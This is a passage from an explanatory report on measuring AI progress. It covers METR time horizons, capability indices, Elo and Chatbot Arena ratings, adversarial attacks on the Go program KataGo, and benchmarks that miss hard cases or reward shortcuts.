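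Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every 207 days, and that the 80% horizon had grown at almost the same rate. They extended the trend to one working month, or 167 hours, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would more likely be 2027 or even late 2026.

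The trend did speed up. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, compared with about eighteen months at the original pace.

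The same report describes progress as getting harder to measure, and an obvious reason is the amount of human time that long tasks require. Timing three people on each of thirty 27-hour tasks would take 2,430 hours, nearly as long as all the human attempts in the original study combined. METR had already been running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

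*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how uncertain the figures had become. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the new Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her original median.

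The tasks had changed by then, so the comparison can't show whether she was right the first time. But 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have grown to about 70 by November. Either the February estimate was too high, or growth was uneven, or an hour on the old tasks didn't equal an hour on the new ones.

### Joining many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

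score = σ(*α* · (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, and the slope is 1 for every benchmark. Model A scores 88% on it, which is a logit of 2, so A's capability is 2. A scores 50% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model B was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 88%, so its capability is 4. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the easy benchmark. Putting the two benchmarks on one scale requires a model that was tested on both, which here is A.

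The real calculation fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three or fewer. Since only differences matter in the formula, they fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The published index uses the same method with newer data and a different scale.

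A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon had an *R*² of 0.85. They extended the capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). This forecast relies on two extrapolations, one of the capability trend over time and one of the straight line from horizons of hours to horizons of weeks.

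They also found that in September 2024 their method would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because developers then introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the full data, growth almost doubled from about April 2024. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the researchers' test falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend the test only as a prompt for further investigation. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures, but cautioned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

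### Do these scales escape the ceiling?

Neither formula has a maximum value, even though every set of tasks has a hardest task. The best-fitting horizon would be infinite for a model that completed every task in METR's set, and so would the best-fitting capability for a model that scored 100% on all 38 benchmarks. Both fitting procedures penalize extreme values, which would keep the published number finite, but that number would then depend on the penalty rather than on how good the model was. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 was an early sign of this problem. METR (2026) acknowledged that even its expanded set had few tasks that the latest models could not do, and said it was working on harder ones.

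Errors in the answer keys cause the opposite problem. On a benchmark with a noise ceiling of 94%, a flawless system has a logit of 2.75, so with a slope of 1 the index would place it just 2.75 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Similar errors make it impossible to measure time horizons at very high reliability. In a list of the measure's limitations published by METR (2026), a lead author of the original study points out that if broken tasks limit every model to 98% success, every model's estimated 99% horizon will be zero. Measuring that horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, whereas the original study had 170 in total.

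A straight line on METR's chart can also include some stretches where models improved a great deal and others where they improved only a little, because equal increases on its logarithmic scale of human time don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

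According to METR's list of limitations, its researchers, like most benchmark builders, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Rapid progress on such tasks partly results from how people chose them. Developers can also train models on anything a program can grade, so results on such tasks tend to overstate what models can do elsewhere. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and the author estimated one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

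Kwa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on the tidier ones. This is good evidence that progress was not confined to the tidiest tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary work, because a program could score even the messy tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, not for an experienced employee.

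The November report added tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The newest models were still "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Expert ratings take longer to collect than automatic scores, and experts can disagree.

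METR responds to doubts about its precision mainly by arguing that the slope of the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. Over the long run this is right. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled nearly 12 times in just over six years. If o3's true horizon were half or twice the published figure, that would remove or add one doubling and change the doubling time by less than 10%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, although a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

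The argument is much weaker for recent changes in speed. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a year contains only 3.3 doublings. If the last horizon in that year were wrong by a factor of two, the true doubling time could be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.1 months. The long-run slope could also be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then have been rated too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

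Ho and colleagues make fewer claims for their scale. They accept that one number cannot describe everything a model can do. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They respond that researchers can apply the method to whichever benchmarks they trust most, as long as enough models have scores on more than one of them. That may improve the scale, but it also makes the result depend on which benchmarks researchers choose. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

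Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to using these scales for forecasts at all. He converted index scores into 80% time horizons, which for matched models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal estimate and 41 times longer than Google's. Such large gaps are hard to dismiss, but the comparison combines several sources of error. He used converted scores rather than METR's own measurements, and employees' requests differ from METR's tasks in context, clarity and sometimes in whether anyone could complete them. His figures are a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models are improving quickly.

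If the line is extended far enough, it becomes unclear what it measures. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, but people rarely spend three years on a project without talking to anyone. According to METR's list, there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone, because the set has no tasks that involve working with a person over several exchanges. Forecasts that far out also depend heavily on whether each doubling is easier than the last. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing that one assumption can move the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

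## What does a rising rating against other players show?

Rating game players on their results against each other avoids a fixed maximum score. The best-known system is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) explains that an Elo rating measures skill relative to a particular pool of players, and that the difference between two ratings estimates how likely one player is to beat the other. Researchers now use similar ratings for chess programs, Go programs and chatbots.

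### How the rating works

If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how surprising the result was. If the most that can change hands is 20 points, beating an equal is worth 10 and beating someone 800 points weaker is worth only 0.2.

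The lead *D* is about 174 times the logit of the expected score, so it grows quickly as the score approaches 100%. A score of 99% corresponds to a lead of about 798 points, and 99.9% to about 1,200. Short matches can't distinguish the two. A player whose true score is 99% has a 37% chance of winning 100 games in a row, and one whose true score is 99.9% has a 90% chance. If a player wins every game, the lead has no finite best estimate, because a larger lead always makes that result more likely. More wins against the same opponent are then very weak evidence of further improvement.

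The Go program ELF OpenGo, for example, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this record shows only that the program's win rate is above about 83%, with 95% confidence, which corresponds to a lead of about 280 rating points. They assumed a lead of 400 points and estimated the strength of other programs from there by comparing programs with each other.

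Rating systems usually avoid the problem by adding stronger opponents. If A is 400 points ahead of B, and B is 400 ahead of C, then A is 800 ahead of C, even if A and C have never played each other. This assumes that advantages add up, so that odds of 10 to 1 at each step become odds of 100 to 1 for A against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are transitive but not additive. In a transitive game, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, though perhaps much less often than additive ratings predict. A long chain of comparisons can therefore put the players in the right order but give the wrong distances between them.

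### When strengths run in a circle

Some games aren't transitive. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one always paper, and one always scissors. Each beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The rating formula then predicts an even contest between any two of them, although the same player in each pair wins every time.

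With a different pool, the ratings can be misleading. Suppose eight players always choose rock, one always chooses paper and one always chooses scissors, and everyone plays everyone else equally often. Paper wins eight of its nine matches. The best-fitting ratings put paper about 340 points above the rocks, and the rocks about 340 above scissors. The formula then gives paper a 98% chance of beating scissors, even though scissors always wins. Paper's rating is high because most of the pool plays rock.

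Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed two remedies. One gives each player extra numbers besides the rating. In the simplest version, the log-odds that player *i* beats player *j* depend on

*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + (*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ*u*ⱼ),

where *r* is the ordinary rating, and *u* and *v* can be read as a position on a map. If rock, scissors and paper sit at equal distances around a circle on that map, the term in brackets is positive for the winner of every pairing and negative for the loser. The researchers demonstrated this on versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

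Their other remedy, Nash averaging, changes how much each opponent counts. In a game where two people each pick a player from the pool to send into a match, a player's weight is how often someone choosing perfectly would pick it. In the pool of ten, the eight rocks would share a third of the weight, and paper and scissors would get a third each. All ten players would then tie, and adding more rocks would not change the ratings. When the researchers applied the method to results on Atari video games, people tied with the best programs of the time, which suggested that those programs had not yet passed human level.

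This matters more in practice when such circles are common. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that the strategies in games people enjoy form a shape like a spinning top. Height stands for general strength, and width for the number of circles among strategies of similar strength. The shape is widest in the middle, where many average strategies beat one another in circles, and narrow at both ends. They found this shape in all nine real games they analysed. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found it in records of chess games, after grouping players by rating.

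If that picture is right, ratings should become more trustworthy as players get stronger. A player who never loses can't be part of a circle, so there must be no circles at the very top. But a program can be far better than any person and still be far from perfect. The nine analyses also could include only strategies that somebody had already thought to try.

### Go programs that lost to weak players

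Wang and colleagues looked for a strategy that nobody had tried against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the amount of searching is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. The researchers estimated that with 512 visits per move, KataGo was more than 600 rating points above the best human player, which means it would have an expected score of about 97% against that player.

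Researchers trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network for its output in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule, training produced a different one.

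Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, where one move can take over an hour on a good home computer.

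The adversary was otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. Over more than 2,300 games on a public server, it reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. A rating calculated only from its games against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, and therefore more than 1,200 above the best human.

The adversary's trick also works without consulting KataGo's network. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

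KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it rarely saw such positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the team's later work, KataGo's developer explains that self-play produces enough ordinary fights between groups of stones for the program to learn them, but too few rings. What it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to rings. KataGo earned its high rating in games where almost nobody built rings, so the weakness hardly affected the rating.

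### How far the defences helped

The weakness was known, simple to describe and easy to teach to human beginners, so it looked like something developers could fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of its practice games (at first 0.08%) from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. For the third, they trained a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

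The first two defences worked well against the adversaries that the programs had trained on. The researchers then trained new adversaries, and the table shows some of the results, including a figure from *Beyond the Board* for the December 2023 version at the higher search level.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
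| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the defences. For example, the May 2024 version may have lost more often than the December 2023 one because it faced a better attacker. All the attacks in the table used some form of ring. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated weakness. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions kept it from taking one back.

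The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program that had been through nine rounds of training when that program used 512 visits. It won only 4% when the program used 4,096 visits, a setting at which the undefended KataGo had lost almost every game. Much more training of this sort might eventually make attacks require too much computing to be practical. But the attackers generally needed far less computing than the programs they beat, and this adversary used less than 5% as much.

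Whether KataGo had reached its goal therefore depends on what the goal was. Its ratings correctly suggested that it was well past the goal of beating people who play normal Go. But they were almost no evidence that it could avoid blunders that a person would easily avoid, because a rating is an average over the opponents a player has faced, and an opponent looking for a weakness will choose the worst case every time.

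### Restoring the contest with a handicap

Even games between KataGo and people had largely stopped being informative, except when someone used the trick. Giving the weaker player a head start is one way to learn more from a fixed opponent. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points of territory according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

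Shin lost the first game badly and said afterwards that winning even one would be hard. He won the second by 4½ points. Avoiding fights and concentrating on territory won him the third by 11½, Seoul Shinmun reported in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). This approach is nearly the opposite of the ring trick, which depends on a large capture.

Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. Shin won two of them, so his true chance of winning under these conditions could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The result also doesn't contradict KataGo's huge estimated rating lead, which applies to games without a handicap. A player who is reliably a few points of territory better will win nearly every such game, and will therefore have a huge rating lead, but can still lose to someone who starts 17 points ahead. The match suggests that the gap in quality of play may be smaller than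 the rating gap implies.

### Chess and general intelligence

Chess ratings have tracked progress well toward one goal, building a program that could beat the best human players, but badly toward another. Programs were rated on the same scale as people, their ratings rose for decades, and Deep Blue's victory in 1997 came roughly when someone following the ratings would have expected it.

The other goal was general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". This was a reasonable guess at the time, but the link between chess skill and broader abilities had been observed only in people. People need memory, planning and years of learning from their mistakes to play chess well, so a strong human player probably has abilities that are useful elsewhere.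 Deep Blue got its results largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could not have played draughts or held a conversation without a new program.

Some later methods were more general. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), although it needed a separately trained network for each game. Its success at all three games was evidence of generality that an extra 500 rating points at chess would not have provided.

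### Draws and perfect play

Ratings have no built-in maximum, but a game can be played perfectly, and most experts think that perfectly played chess is a draw. If so, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. Suppose a perfect player meets a very strong program, wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the rest. It scores 51%, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 7 points. Rating gains therefore shrink towards zero as programs get close to perfect play, but a small gain might also mean that the developers have run out of ideas.

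Organisers of matches between chess programs often reduce draws by starting from positions in which one side has an advantage. This makes small differences in strength easier to see, but it also makes the rating gap between two programs depend partly on the choice of starting positions.

Players who never make a losing mistake can have different ratings. Suppose two such players face the same pool of ordinary opponents. One sets traps, wins 60% of its games and draws the rest, so it scores 80%. The other plays any safe move, wins 20% and draws the rest, so it scores 60%. The first is rated about 170 points higher, although neither ever loses. A perfect player's rating therefore depends on how well it exploits other players' mistakes, so no single rating corresponds to perfect play.

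### Ratings from votes between chatbots

A chess game has an undisputed result, but a comparison of two chatbots does not. The website Chatbot Arena, described by its creators in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), has used visitors' votes instead since 2023. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected over 3 million votes by 2025, and criticises it for letting some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result.

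The site has calculated ratings both with Elo's game-by-game updates and with the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry uses essentially the same formula but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. A lead of 50 points means voters would choose the higher-rated model about 57% of the time. This modest preference may reflect style as much as accuracy.

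Voters can reward a correct answer only if they can tell that it is correct. Someone who asks which of two medicines is safer may not know the answer, and may choose the reply that is longer, better laid out or more confident. In August 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced a correction for length and formatting. It added the differences in these features between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which then estimated the model's rating and the effect of style together. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, the small model GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

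Suppose voters choose model X over model Y 64% of the time, a lead of 100 rating points, and X's answers are usually longer. If votes on many other pairs show that this much extra length adds about 70 points, X's corrected lead is 30 points, and we would expect X to win only 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

Correcting a rating for answer length can remove too much or too little. A long answer may win because it includes a warning that the short one left out, and the correction then removes credit for real quality along with the padding. It also can't adjust for anything it doesn't measure, such as flattery. The corrected rating is useful mainly as a check. If a model's lead disappears after the correction, it would be unwise to treat that lead as evidence of greater ability.

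A single ranking also hides disagreements between voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging everyone's votes treats them as if they all wanted the same things. Disagreement can even make the majority's preferences circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. All three models get the same rating, although every voter has a clear favourite.

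Ratings based on comparisons also cannot show whether the answers are good enough, because a narrow choice between two excellent answers counts the same as a narrow choice between two useless ones. The "both are bad" button records some of this missing information, but voters may not apply the same standard over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that came up often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

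People who voted repeatedly became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Harder requests might explain part of the rise in harshness. The researchers could not read the requests to check this. But the rise remained when they controlled for language, subject and difficulty labels, and it appeared even among easy requests in English. They identified voters by internet address, so some "voters" may have been several people. Still, the most likely explanation is that people's standards rose as they got used to better models.

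Comparisons between models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model in each unchanged pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that named a winner, which is a good reason to use relative ratings when comparing models over time. Over the whole period, models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Yet the share of all votes that went to "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

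## What can a nearly perfect benchmark score leave out?

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks are easier than the ones people need done, a system can score close to 100% and still fail often in use. Even when the tasks are well chosen, an average can hide failures that matter, because some jobs require a system to be right every time.

### How hard cases drop out

Benchmark builders look for short tasks, so that they can run thousands of them, and self-contained ones, so that a model doesn't need to consult a company's files or a colleague. They also want tasks that people can label cheaply and a program can grade. These criteria are sensible, but they make hard cases less likely to be included, even though builders rarely intend to avoid them. For example, a customer's question about a late parcel fits in two lines and has one right answer. A complaint that involves three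 phone calls and a disputed promise is much longer, and two experienced clerks may disagree about what the company owes.

Suppose a firm collects 1,000 real requests, 700 ordinary and 300 hard, and filters them in turn for length, context, ease of labelling and ease of grading. If each filter keeps 90% of the ordinary requests and half of the hard ones, about 459 ordinary requests and 19 hard ones remain. Hard requests have fallen from 30% of the total to 4%, although nobody decided to remove them.

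A system that handles 99% of ordinary requests and 40% of hard ones would score about 97% on what is left. On a test with no hard cases at all, it would score 99%. Its success rate on the firm's real requests would be

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.813,

or 81.3%.

A team that watches only the 99% figure is likely to work on the wrong problem. Out of 1,000 real requests, the system fails on 187, and 180 of those are hard ones. If the team fixed every error on ordinary requests, the benchmark score would reach 100%, but the success rate on real requests would rise only to 82%. Raising success on hard requests from 40% to 50% would bring that rate to 84.3% without changing the benchmark score. A rival system that handles 97% of ordinary requests and 70% of hard ones would score lower on the benchmark but succeed on 88.9% of real requests.

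In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected to treating any fixed set of tasks as a measure of general ability. They argued that researchers had done this with a few influential benchmarks, such as ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language, by reading top scores as milestones on the way to flexible, general AI. They compared these benchmarks to a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world, which Grover visits in a Sesame Street children's book. Their objection is much weaker against a test with a narrow purpose, since a test of reading handwritten postcodes, for example, can cover nearly everything a sorting office needs.

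These benchmarks lack what psychologists call content validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as the degree to which a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. For that review, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The builders of 27% of them used convenience sampling, which means using whatever tasks were easy to get. One benchmark in the review reuses problems from an exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is little evidence that a model can handle calculations with large, awkward numbers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so many of the reported leads may also have been too small to mean anything.

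Comparing a benchmark with similar ones is a useful check, but it may not reveal what the benchmark leaves out. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities. But scores can also correlate closely because the tests all leave out the same thing. If every mathematics benchmark requires a final answer that a program can check, none of them measures whether a model can decide which problem is worth working on.

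### New photographs for ImageNet

The most direct way to find out what a test omits is to build another one and compare the scores. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these than on the original photographs.

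The latest models lost the least on the new test, which is the opposite of what we would expect if years of competition had fitted the models to the old one. The ranking stayed almost exactly the same, and each point gained on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. The old scores were therefore useful for comparing models, but they were a poor estimate of how often any model would be right.

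Recht and his colleagues traced much of the drop to how they chose the photographs. They had shown each candidate to about ten paid workers and recorded how many agreed that it contained a given object. For the main test set, they tried to match the level of agreement in the original. When they accepted only photographs on which at least 70% of workers agreed, the average drop shrank to about 3 points. When they took the photographs with the most agreement, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original. A small change in how clear a photograph had to be, made to keep the labels reliable, moved the score by 14 points.

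Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that the main test set was harder than Recht's team had intended. Only ten workers judged each photograph, so some pictures got seven votes by luck when six would be typical, and the new candidates included many such pictures. After correcting for this, Engstrom's team could explain all but 3.6 of the 11.7 points that models had lost on average. The correction makes the models look better, but it also strengthens the case that a score depends heavily on which pictures the builders include.

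Later models narrowed the gap. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web and did not need ImageNet's own training examples. It tied with an older network, ResNet-101, at 76.2% on the original test, but that tie did not show how much better CLIP would do on other photographs. On the new photographs, CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, so CLIP's drop was about half as large. On another set, which researchers had chosen because the photographs fooled networks like ResNet-101, CLIP scored 77% and ResNet-101 about 3%.

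### Shortcuts in language tests

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. By 2019, BERT, a language model from Google, answered about 84% of the pairs correctly on MNLI, the standard collection of such pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) suspected that BERT was using shortcuts that happen to work on most of MNLI, and they described three of them.

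| Shortcut | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|
| If all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, answer "yes" | "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge" |
| If the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, answer "yes" | "The pilot beside the nurse laughed" does not imply "The nurse laughed" |
| If the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, answer "yes" | "If the baker left, the shop closed" does not imply "The baker left" |

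MNLI's training data does little to discourage shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 on which it fails, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. They then built HANS, a test in which each shortcut fails on half of the pairs. BERT was consistently wrong on those pairs, scoring far below the 50% expected from guessing, as a model using the shortcuts would.

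McCoy and other colleagues later trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, changing only the random elements of training. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, like the one about the judge and the lawyer, they scored from 0% to 66%. The MNLI scores did not show which copies had partly learned what word order means and which had not learned it at all.

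More training on varied text helped. Lifu Tu and colleagues reported in 2020 that larger pre-trained models did better on tests of this kind, mainly because they could learn from the few counterexamples in the training data. A few hundred counterexamples were enough for some models but not for others, so the missing cases did not permanently limit the method.

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a clearer case of a gap that closed. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as a test of common sense. Its questions come in pairs, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". The system has to say what "it" refers to, which takes much the same knowledge as Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. Because changing one word reverses the answer, a system that ignores that word gets exactly half the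 questions right.

According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the Winograd Schema Challenge got 57.1% of the original 285 questions right in 2018. A year later, a version of the language model RoBERTa got 90.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) accepts that systems had beaten the test, though the winning systems had trained on similar problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema* attributes the defeat to weaknesses in the test that a system can exploit without human-level intelligence.

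That explanation was reasonable in 2019, and researchers tested it by building WinoGrande, a much larger set from which they removed questions answerable by word association. RoBERTa's best score fell to 79%, compared with 94% for people. But in 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5% with only five examples in its prompt. Some of the early success came from shortcuts, but later systems solved most of the questions designed to block those shortcuts.

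SimpleBench, a more recent test, followed the same pattern. It has more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many with trick wording, and was designed to favour people over language models. At first, people without special knowledge beat the best models on it. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and the team has since crossed out the statement on its website that this is better than every model tested. Nine people are too few for a precise baseline, but the test no longer clearly favours people.

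### Right once or right every time

Adding the missing cases to a test doesn't help with jobs where one mistake ruins the result. Small error rates compound over a long task, as they do over a long answer marked by exact match. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 100-step task only 36.6% of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

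Real systems can do better than this because they sometimes correct their own mistakes. If the system catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step and it finishes the task 90% of the time, even though its first attempts are no more accurate. A test that scores single steps doesn't measure this ability, so it can underrate a system.

Another way to measure reliability is to give a system the same task several times. The usual notation is easy to misread. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* do. For a task on which each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, these are

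pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

| Chance of success on one try | At least one of 8 tries succeeds | All 8 tries succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 17% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99% |

The better measure depends on whether someone can pick out the successful attempts and discard the rest. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes, so pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, measures how useful the model is to her. An airline whose model changes customers' bookings can't discard the conversations in which it made a mistake, so it needs to know how consistently the model succeeds.

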